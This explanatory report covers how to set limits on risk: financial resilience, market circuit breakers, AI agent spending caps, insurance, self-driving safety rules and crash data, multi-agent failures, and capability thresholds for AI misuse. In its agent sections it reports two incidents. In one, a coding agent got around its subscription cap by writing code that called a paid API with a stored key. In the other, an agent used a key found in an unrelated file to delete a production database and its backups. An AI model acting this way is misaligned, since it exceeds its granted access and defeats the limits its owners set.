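The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which wrote rules for banks, insurers, payment firms and others, reviewed firms' annual self-assessments a year after the March 2025 deadline. FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) reports good progress, with firms investing in standby data centres and backups that nobody can alter. But many firms would still struggle to stay within their tolerances after a severe cyber attack or a major outage at a supplier. The regulator cited the 2025 outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare as examples of what firms should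 test. Because the evidence comes largely from the firms themselves, it is a better guide to their preparations than to how quickly they would recover.

### Pausing the stock market

Stock exchanges limit a crash by stopping trade for a while. American exchanges introduced market-wide halts, or circuit breakers, after the crash of 1987. The current triggers are falls in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close:

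| Fall | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | trading stops for 15 minutes, if the fall comes before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | trading stops for 15 minutes, if the fall comes before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | trading stops for the rest of the day |

These halts stopped the whole market once in 1997 and four times in March 2020, according to Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?*. Since the flash crash of 2010, regulators have also approved pauses for individual shares. If a share's price reaches the edge of a band around its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes.

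A trading halt gives traders time to find out what is happening and buyers time to arrive. But traders know where the triggers are, and anyone who needs cash today will not want to be stuck when trading stops. Suppose selling now means accepting a price 1% too low, while being stuck would cost the trader 8%. If the chance of a halt is 10%, waiting costs 0.8% on average, so the trader waits. If other people's sales raise that chance to 20%, waiting costs 1.6%, so the trader sells too, which makes a halt even more likely.

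Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market with a trading halt and found that price swings grow sharply as the market nears the trigger, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Their data support the model's predictions. In the model, a halt can make investors better or worse off overall.

China's stock market circuit breakers seem to have worked badly in January 2016. The new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both triggers on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the authorities then suspended the rules. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to calm the market and added to volatility. The second trigger was only two percentage points below the first, so traders who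 came back from the short pause had good reason to sell quickly, before the market closed for the day.

The wider evidence is less clear. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, found that researchers still disagreed about halts after nearly three decades of study. A market that has just fallen 6% is likely to be volatile whether or not it has a trigger at 7%, so the trigger's own effect is hard to measure. The model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* predicts that basing the halt on volatility instead of price would weaken the magnet effect.

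### Spending caps for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can act for its user, for example by running programs, buying things or changing records. Its owner can limit the damage from a mistake without knowing how often the agent makes one.

A spending cap is the simplest limit, but many so-called caps only send a warning. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets and explains that an alert typically arrives after the agent has committed the money. The cases come from public bug reports, so they show that overruns recur in many systems but not how common they are.

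A hard cap has to block spending before it happens. In the method OpenAI describes for developers, a program calculates the most the next run could cost and reserves that amount. It starts the run only if the budget can cover that amount, then records the actual cost.

Several agents that share a budget can still overspend it if the cap is badly written. If $10 is left and five agents check the balance at the same moment, each may start an $8 task, and together they spend $40. In Khan's tests, agents with a carelessly written shared counter overspent in all 30 runs, but they never overspent when the counter handled one request at a time. However, Khan's cautious default method set aside four to six times what the runs actually cost, and it doesn't give a firm limit for models whose hidden reasoning is billed and unpredictable in length.

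An agent may also get around a spending cap by switching to a close substitute that the cap does not cover. *My codex session hit its subscription limit, then wrote its own metered-API*, a developer's account of a July 2026 incident, describes a coding agent that used up its subscription allowance and then wrote programs that called a paid service directly, using a key stored in its working folder. The developer had set a limit of $600, but the month's bill came to $812.

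### Nine seconds to delete a database

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem while working in a test environment. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete storage at the cloud company Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups. Some rental companies could not find bookings for customers who had come to collect their cars.

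Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake. The company explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) that anyone who deleted storage through its website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent had used the programming interface, where deletion was immediate. The key also gave access to the customer's whole account, far more than the work needed. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

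PocketOS got its records back but was out of action for 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Its customers spent a day without the records. A company in this position needs one limit on how much data it can lose and another on how long it can go without the data.

An undo feature often covers only some kinds of damage. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer erased the contents of a database but left the storage in place. The customer asked for the same recovery that PocketOS got, and Railway replied that the two cases were very different.

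When an agent does harm gradually, the owner can limit the total by reacting quickly:

harm = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to revoke access).

Suppose a faulty agent issues four wrong refunds a minute, each worth £50. If staff notice after 20 minutes and cut off its access 10 minutes later, the company loses £6,000. To keep the loss below £1,000, staff would have to do both in under five minutes. The company could instead cap the agent at 20 refunds until somebody reviews them, which would work even if nobody was watching. Nobody could have reacted within the nine seconds at PocketOS, so only a delay, a backup or a less powerful key could have helped.

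Before owners hand actions to an agent, they therefore need to know which ones they can reverse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair. It also warns that an undo command may not reverse all of an action's effects. For example, restoring a file on one computer does not recall a copy the company has already released.

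Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five levels of reversibility and draft ratings for 536 tools that agents use. Their ratings disagreed with the tools' own labels for 118 of the 481 tools where they could compare the two. Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the draft ratings, but an owner should not rely on a label without testing the undo. Few designers seem to provide an undo at all. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll back mistakes in only 27 of 435 works.

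### When everyone loses at once

A bank can restore its payments more easily if other banks are still working, and an insurer can pay one customer because most of the others have not made a claim. Both depend on losses being at least partly independent.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing £1 million in a computer failure. The insurer expects to pay £10 million a year. If the failures are independent, a fund of £20 million will cover all the claims in about 99.85% of years. Now suppose all 1,000 firms rely on one cloud provider, and their computers fail only when it does. The expected cost is still £10 million a year, but it comes as a single £1 billion bill about once a century, and the fund covers 2% of it.

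Impact tolerances set separately for each firm can miss weaknesses that the firms share. A thousand firms may all plan to move to the same backup supplier or call the same specialists. Each plan could pass its own test and still fail if all the firms need that supplier or those specialists on the same day. A regulator would have to test the firms together to find this out.

### Does insurance make people careless?

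Insurance spreads a loss, but it can also make the loss bigger by weakening the customer's reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard. In the fraud example, suppose an insurer pays 80% of the losses and charges a premium that does not depend on what the business spends on prevention. The business now bears only 2e^(−s) million of the fraud, so its own costs are lowest when

2e^(−s) = 1, which gives s = ln 2 ≈ 0.7.

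Once insured, the business cuts its spending on fraud prevention from £2.3 million to £0.7 million, and fraud losses rise from £1 million to £5 million. The insurer must charge at least £4 million to cover its share, so the business is worse off on average than it was without insurance.

An insurer can avoid this by charging careful customers less, provided it can check how careful they are. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to check this. Insurers learned to price the risk but not to make customers reduce it. Insurance for AI companies may have the same problem unless somebody develops those checks.

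### Pricing disasters that have not happened

After the attacks of September 2001, many people thought terrorism was uninsurable. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires certain insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, and the federal government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Insurers still pay a deductible and a share of the rest, which gives them a reason to price the risk carefully.

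Under the programme, the Treasury also publishes a detailed scenario each year of an attack that has never happened, and insurers must estimate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware shuts down a large cloud provider. Estimated total losses from one modelled attack on nuclear power plants exceeded $240 billion.

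On 24 August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit proposed that the US government run a similar exercise for AI disasters. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year, and almost all large insurers respond because the law requires them to. Carpenter and colleagues expect the scenarios to help identify countermeasures even if the loss estimates are rough, and think that having to put figures on a scenario would calm some exaggerated fears.

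The Treasury's question suits strategic risk because it is about how much an attack would cost if one happened, so insurers can answer it without guessing what terrorists will choose. The answer could support a target like the harbour patrol's limit on expected damage. For example, a regulator could require that the failure of any single cloud provider cost no more than a stated amount.

A companion paper, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), asks insurers for probabilities as well. It divides disasters into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Suppose there are ten possible kinds of AI disaster, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and a cost of $100 billion. The true expected loss is $1 billion a year. An estimate based on 20 years without such a disaster would be zero. A team that has imagined four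 of the ten would estimate $400 million, which is closer, but the team cannot tell how much is missing.

Attackers who react would also make the probabilities hard to estimate, a problem the loss estimates mostly avoid. Insurers count only what their policies cover, so the total would omit uninsured harm. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge in the August proposal that an AI disaster might be global and set off others, which would make it much harder to price than an explosion at a known address. The exercise seems worth its small cost, but a low total would be weak evidence that the risk is low.

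### Harm that nobody can repair

A business that loses £1 million a year to fraud can carry on indefinitely, because each year's sales pay for that year's losses. Sales can't make up for a loss that ends the business. With a 1% chance of such a loss each year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, however profitable the other years are.

An impact tolerance has no meaning for a disaster that kills most of humanity, since there would be no service to restore and perhaps nobody to restore it. Insurance could not help either. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* recommends catastrophe bonds for losses too large for ordinary insurers. Investors in these bonds lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds could pay for rebuilding after a major cyber attack, but only if there are still workers to hire and functioning markets.

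Smaller harms can be irreversible too. A company can revoke an agent's key in a minute, but it cannot recall model weights that a thief has copied or a dangerous recipe that strangers have downloaded. In these cases the limit has to apply before the harm becomes irreversible, to what the agent can reach or what the company releases. Railway's 48-hour delay lets a customer stop a deletion, but only if the customer notices within that time.

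## What can one system be held to when others can cause the accident?

A fatal car crash is also irreversible, and no carmaker can rule one out, because other drivers may cause it. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway may be too hemmed in by traffic to avoid a lorry that swerves towards it. A target of zero crashes would hold the carmaker responsible for what the lorry driver does, but the carmaker can still make commitments about how its own car behaves.

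### A promise never to cause a crash

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a promise of this kind, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The three worked at Mobileye, which develops automated driving. A car that follows RSS may be in a crash but should never cause one, and it should allow for other people's reasonable mistakes. RSS is based on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could hurt others.

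"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" first considers a probability target. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per million hours, and the paper assumes that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. The target would then be one fatal crash per billion hours, the same figure as the aviation limit. At 30 miles an hour, a billion hours of test driving is 30 billion miles, and any change to the driving software would mean starting again.

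Simulated miles do not solve the problem, because a simulator has to predict how people will react to the car. It may do this well for one version of the software but fail to predict people's confusion if the next version makes an odd manoeuvre.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets five rules for a car. It must not hit the car ahead, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is limited and avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets these rules as allowing assertive driving but forbidding aggressive driving, and notes that the line between the two depends on what a society accepts.

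### The safe following distance

The rule about the car ahead becomes a formula. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it ever will. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes. The smallest safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B,

or zero if this comes out negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b is the least it will then brake, and B is the most the front car will brake. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

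Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles an hour). The rear car responds in half a second, accelerates by at most 2 m/s² and then brakes by at least 4 m/s². The front car brakes by at most 8 m/s². The gap is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

If the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never runs into the car ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms with a computer-assisted proof that the rules for following distance prevent collisions. If every car followed all the RSS rules and the assumptions held, there would be no crashes.

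One of those assumptions is the front car's hardest braking, which the rear car has no way of knowing. The choice makes a large difference to the gap and to how many cars a lane can carry (assuming that each is 5 metres long):

| Assumed limit on the front car's braking | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32 m | 1,940 |
| 8 m/s² | 40 m | 1,590 |
| no limit | 65 m | 1,020 |

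The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about how hard other drivers brake. If a car follows at 32 metres and the one in front brakes at 8 m/s² instead of the assumed 6, the rear car could hit it at about 8 metres per second, or 18 miles an hour, even though it followed the formula. A maker that chose its own figure could shorten the gap, and give passengers a quicker ride, by assuming that other drivers brake gently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these figures.

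The maker could also shorten the gap by fitting better brakes. If the rear car always braked at 8 m/s² or more, it would need a gap of only 13 metres. But the driver behind it would then have to stop just as quickly, and American crash records on anti-lock brakes suggest that some would not.

### What the law asks for

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads should be safer with them than without them. The first aim concerns how the vehicles drive and the second concerns total harm on the roads, so automated vehicles could meet one aim without meeting the other.

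UN Regulation 157, which countries adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, says that a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For a vehicle that cuts in, the 2020 text turns "preventable" into a calculation. The system must avoid the collision if the time left before impact is more than

v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

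where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. This allows 0.35 seconds to respond, followed by braking at 6 m/s². If the other vehicle is 10 metres per second slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or about 12 metres. The system must therefore avoid a vehicle that cuts in 15 metres ahead, but the rule does not require it to avoid one that cuts in at 10 metres.

An engineer can test a car against this formula on a track, which is much harder with the British wording, "careful and competent". But the formula's timing starts only when the other vehicle's wheel is over the line. A careful driver may notice the vehicle drifting towards the line and slow down earlier, and the British wording can cover that.

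### What the crash records show

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The study was for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund.

Driverless car companies had to report even slight scrapes, while people often do not report quite serious crashes. To make the two comparable, the researchers read the description of each driverless crash and kept only those they thought a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left Waymo with 64 crashes in 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. The researchers thought Waymo's car was, or might have been, the main cause of ten of the 64.

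Waymo has published newer figures, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It counts every crash regardless of fault, and compares the total with what human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone. The reduction varied with the type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
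|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Vehicle and pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The last row accounts for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often than human-driven cars. The 40% reduction could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. The difference between the two reductions is roughly what one would expect if a car can control its own driving much better than that of the driver behind it.

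Both comparisons have limits. Teoh and colleagues relied on their own judgement of often vague descriptions, and their human figures cover a wider area than Waymo served. Nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo's own figures include an estimate of unreported injury crashes, and without it the 82% would be nearer three quarters. Neither comparison covers motorways or other companies' cars. Even so, the difference is too large for these problems to explain fully.

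Waymo's 271 million miles are still too few to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had around six over that distance. A fleet would show a clear improvement only if it had no more than one. The mileage is less than 1% of the 30 billion miles in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' calculation, and it combines several versions of the software.

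The figures also do not show directly whether Waymo meets the British standard, because the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Suppose such driving accounts for a tenth of all miles and has ten times the crash rate of careful driving. The average is then 1.9 times the careful rate, and a car with a crash rate 68% below average is about 40% below the careful rate. If such driving instead has 30 times the careful rate, the average is 3.9 times the careful rate, and the same car is 25% above the careful rate. Researchers cannot settle this from crash records alone, because they do not know how many miles people drive while drunk.

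### Blameless cars and total harm

A self-driving car that is never at fault in a crash can still make the roads more dangerous. Suppose one version of the software is at fault in one crash per million miles, and other drivers run into the car four times over the same distance. A new version brakes hard at every shadow that might be an obstacle. It is never at fault, but other drivers run into the car seven times per million miles. A target based on fault would favour the new version, even though it is in seven crashes instead of five.

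RSS requires a car to avoid a crash when it safely can, which reduces this problem. But it does not require a car to escape a vehicle approaching fast from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered such a duty and saw that it could contradict the duty to brake for the car in front. Without it, a car can work out an acceleration limit for each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest, which the proof depends on.

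Total harm also depends on how far the cars drive. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase all traffic by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. But the break-even point depends on how much human driving the service replaces. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, about five and a half driverless miles carry the same risk as one human mile. If a taxi replaces a private car and drives twice as far, including the empty drive to the pick-up, injury crashes fall by nearly two thirds. If it replaces a train journey, or a trip that nobody would otherwise have made, it adds injury crashes however well it drives. Teoh and colleagues also warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit.

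A regulator has a reason to set one target for how a car drives and another for total injuries, as the British Act in effect does. The maker can reasonably be held responsible for how the car drives, but total injuries depend partly on fares, parking and public transport, which governments and taxi companies mostly decide.

### A robot that cannot move

The opposite danger is that a system that guards against everything other people might do may be unable to act. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Suppose a delivery robot has to pass a person standing in the middle of a corridor 10 metres wide. The person can walk 1.5 metres a second in any direction, so in just over three seconds they could be anywhere across the corridor. If the robot needs four seconds to get past and must be certain of not meeting them, it cannot set off.

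People get through crowds because they expect others to make a little room. A robot can do the same only if its designers let it rely on some cooperation, and it will then occasionally bump into someone who does not cooperate.

The formula for following distance has a mild version of the problem. If there is no limit on how hard the front car might brake, a car has to treat everything ahead as if it were already standing still, which gives the 65-metre gap in the table. On a busy road, other drivers would keep pulling into a gap that long, forcing the car to keep dropping back. Changing lanes would be harder still if a car could never make anyone else slow down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that reading of "careful" as too cautious for most societies. They also observe that a car could not leave the car park if it had to avoid every position in which others could hit it. *Generating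 Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also describes avoiding all such situations as neither meaningful nor possible.

Standing still does not remove the risk either. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 28 happened while Waymo's car was stationary. Many of those cars may have been waiting at a red light, so the figure is not evidence that stopping was a mistake. But a car that stops too readily gives others more chances to hit it. People may also learn that a very cautious car always gives way, and start to step out or cut in front of it. The car would then make even slower progress than its designers calculated.

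### When agents deal with other firms' agents

The same difficulty arises with software agents that buy, book and negotiate, because the result depends on other companies' agents. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which competing booking agents reserve restaurant tables their users may not need. Each agent does what its user wants, but restaurants end up fully booked with tables sitting empty.

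Three restaurants with 50 tables each can seat 150 parties. Suppose each party's agent books a table at all three and cancels two at the last minute. The first 50 parties take every booking, and the other 100 get no table while 100 tables stand empty. If the restaurants respond by accepting three bookings for each table, every party gets a booking, but 70 may turn up at the most popular restaurant, which has only 50 tables.

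A developer who tested one of these agents alone would find nothing wrong, because it always gets a table. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, concludes that such failures "do not decompose across individual agents". *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) makes the same point with invented scenarios, including one in which trading agents in an electricity market all buy or sell together.

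It is also hard to say which agent caused the failure. Under RSS, blame for a road accident falls on whichever car failed to respond properly after the moment when the gap became unsafe. The restaurants have no equivalent moment, and a promise never to cause an accident means little without a definition of what counts as causing one.

Agents can also fail together because they make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that err at random would choose the same wrong answer only a third of the time.

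Suppose a supplier's agent prepares invoices and a customer's agent checks them, and each misreads the contract in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. The customer misses the error only if the two mistakes match, which would happen in 0.33% of cases if mistakes matched at random and in 0.6% at the rate Kim and colleagues measured. The real figure could be higher, because both agents may struggle with the same difficult contracts. But the experiment compared models' separate answers, without any interaction between agents from different firms, so it measures one cause of joint failure and not how often joint failures happen.

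Field evidence is also thin. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that few organisations deliberately connected their agents to one another, and that most agents facing customers had narrow tasks. They also warn that a firm may think it controls every agent in a system when a customer is in fact using an agent at the other end. What the firm can do about a failure depends on who sets the rules:

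| Setting | Who can set rules for every agent | What one firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's own agents | the firm | change any agent, or restore the whole system to an earlier state |
| Several firms in a shared marketplace | the marketplace, or the firms by agreement | correct its own agents and rely on the shared rules for the rest |
| The open internet | nobody | check the other agent's messages, limit what it can do, or refuse to deal with it |

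One of the controls Reid and colleagues recommend most strongly is to make agents exchange structured forms instead of free text. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent a sentence that leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the booking agent would have seen that the airport field was empty and asked. A form would not help in the restaurant example, where every booking is complete and correct.

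Reid and colleagues also suggest using different models for work and for checking, though the results from Kim and colleagues imply that this helps less than one might hope. Shared logs and registers of agents' identities can help firms trace what happened. In the restaurant example, a register could let the restaurants see that one party holds three tables for the same evening, so they could refuse two of the bookings or charge a deposit. If only one restaurant charged deposits, it might lose customers to the other two.

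Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test agents against other agents that adapt to them. A simulation with 150 copies of the booking agent would reveal the empty tables before any real diners were affected. But a developer does not usually have copies of its competitors' agents, so it would have to guess how they behave, and they may change once the new agent is in use.

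## How is a limit on catastrophic AI risk turned into a requirement?

An AI developer can control its own model better than it can predict other people's agents, but the worst harm its model could do still depends on other people. A model that helps a student understand a virus might also help someone turn one into a weapon. To limit this risk, someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable and describe how it could happen. They can then work out how capable a model would have to be to increase that harm too much, and which safeguards would reduce that increase to a tolerable level.

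### From deaths to a safeguard

Every number in this example is invented. A government decides that an AI model may add at most one expected death a year through a particular kind of biological attack. A successful attack would kill about 1,000 people, so the model may add at most 0.001 successful attacks a year.

Without the model, two groups a year attempt the attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 2 × 0.001, or 0.002 a year. With the model's help, each group's chance rises to 0.5%:

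2 × 0.005 = 0.01 a year.

The model therefore adds 0.008 successful attacks a year, eight times the limit. Safeguards have to prevent 0.007 of that 0.008, which is 87.5%.

The same figures give a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. With two attempts a year, a model with no safeguards stays within the limit if it raises the chance of success from 0.1% to no more than 0.15%, because 2 × (0.0015 − 0.001) = 0.001. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so the developer needs to use a test score as a proxy, such as the share of difficult laboratory problems the model solves. Experts have to judge which score corresponds to 0.15%.

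The calculation so far assumes two attempts a year, with or without the model. But an attack that is five times as likely to succeed may tempt more people to try. If six groups a year try with the model's help, the expected number of successful attacks is 6 × 0.005, or 0.03, which is 0.028 more than without the model. Safeguards then have to prevent 0.027 of that increase, or about 96%, compared with 87.5% for two attempts, even though the model is the same.

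Even 96% is enough only if the four new groups give up when the model refuses to help them. If they carry on without it, they add 4 × 0.001, or 0.004, successful attacks a year, and no safeguard on the model can meet the limit. But if they hear that the safeguards are good, they may never start, in which case 87.5% is enough. The requirement therefore depends on a guess about what these groups will do, which depends partly on the safeguards.

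### Why developers set limits on capability

Most developers leave out the first half of this calculation and start from what the model can do. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared the thresholds that companies had published for cyber attacks. Four of them, shortened, are:

| Developer | The model crosses the threshold if it... |
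|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities |
| Amazon | gives a moderately skilled person "material uplift" in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating attacks on them |
| Google | helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm "at severe scale" |
| Magic | makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find unknown vulnerabilities or break critical infrastructure |

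Thresholds like these generally don't include probabilities. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) explains that capability tests are relatively simple to run and avoid uncertain estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be. For example, a developer can count the hacking tasks its model completes, but would have to estimate how many criminals would use the model.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that companies decide how much risk is too much and use that limit to set capability thresholds. Companies would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because risk estimates were still too unreliable to use directly.

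If a company skips the first step, it is hard to tell whether its threshold is set correctly. Ziosi and colleagues note that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are, which makes it harder for companies to justify the safeguards tied to those thresholds. In the biological example, a model with the same test score needed safeguards that stopped 87.5% of the added risk in one case and 96% in the other. A nuclear regulator also uses a proxy when it limits core damage, but the path from a melted core to deaths nearby depends much less on human intent.

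The tests also have weaknesses. A low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do. Caputo and colleagues warn that models have "jagged" abilities, so one could do badly on the chosen test and still be very good at another step of an attack. Many thresholds are also vaguely worded. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a model that raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.15% provides "material" help.

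### Sorting systems by expected harm

Caputo and colleagues prefer that developers use risk tiers, which sort AI systems by the harm they are likely to cause and set safeguards for each tier in advance. In their example, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might both be unacceptable.

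Caputo and colleagues think this would work best for cyber attacks. Companies already report many incidents, and attackers will probably use AI to break into badly defended systems before well-defended ones, so small harms should give some warning of large ones. There is no comparable record for loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Where numbers would be too uncertain, they recommend describing a harmful scenario and assigning tiers by how much of it has come true. They would use capability thresholds only where scenarios don't work either.

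A regulator could let each company choose its own safeguards as long as the remaining risk is low enough, or could prescribe the safeguards for each tier. The first option gives companies a reason to find cheaper and better safeguards, but it depends on sound estimates of how much each safeguard reduces risk. Suppose the developer in the biological example has a filter that stops 70% of the added risk and account checks that stop 60%. If they fail independently, together they stop 88% (1 − 0.3 × 0.4), which is just enough for two attempts a year but well short of what six would require. If everyone who evades the filter also gets past the account checks, the two together stop only 70%.

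The second option suits safeguards that nearly every powerful model needs, such as protection against theft of its weights. Caputo and colleagues conclude that if attackers can remove or get around every safeguard, an extremely capable system may belong in the unacceptable tier no matter which safeguards the developer adds.

### Putting numbers on the chain

Some researchers have tried to estimate such chains for real threats. Murray and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method with these main steps:

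1. Choose a few representative scenarios, such as a criminal gang using ransomware against small businesses.
2. Break each scenario into events, and estimate the frequency, chance of success and damage without AI.
3. Choose test scores that indicate how much a model would help with each event.
4. Ask experts what the figures would be for a model with a given score.
5. Combine the answers into an estimate of total harm.

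In the fourth step, the experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group, and then estimate again. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, and the researchers combine the second-round estimates. The procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence. The researchers also simulated it with language models in place of the experts.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyber attack. They estimated separately how AI changes the number of attacks (for example, from two attempts to six) and the chance that each one succeeds (for example, from 0.1% to 0.5%). They also examined which factors contributed most to the uncertainty in the total. To keep the models manageable, they treated each step as either succeeding or failing, which leaves out partial successes.

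Uncertainty grows quickly when several guesses are multiplied. In the biological example, the best guess was that the model would add eight deaths a year (2 attempts × 0.4 percentage points × 1,000 deaths). Suppose experts are 90% sure that each factor lies between a third of the best guess and three times it. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a log scale, the 90% range for the product runs from about 1.2 deaths a year to about 54. To keep the addition to one death a year, safeguards would have to stop 16% of the added risk at the low end and 98% at the high end.

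Publishing "87.5%" alone from such a calculation would be misleading. The range is useful because the government can use it to decide which guess to improve. Better intelligence about the number of attempts could narrow the range considerably, whereas running the same capability test more carefully would improve only one of the three factors.

### A network for phishing

Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which Barrett and colleagues also used. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain factors, with arrows showing which ones affect which. Each factor has probabilities that depend on the factors with arrows leading to it, so new evidence about one can change the estimates for others.

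Their own example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. The network links the quality of AI-written messages and the company's email filter to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. The example is only an illustration and doesn't estimate the actual risk, because they have not run the expert survey that would supply the probabilities.

A small calculation shows how such a network would work. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people clicked on 54% of phishing emails from a fully automated AI system, about the same as for human experts' emails, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose a company's filter stops 97% of both ordinary and AI-written phishing emails. Out of 10,000 emails sent, employees would click on 36 if the emails were ordinary and 162 if they were written by AI. If the filter stopped only 90%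 of the AI-written emails, employees would click on 540.

Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that the filter is this weak against AI and an 80% chance that it still stops 97%. Their estimate is

0.2 × 540 + 0.8 × 162 ≈ 238 clicks.

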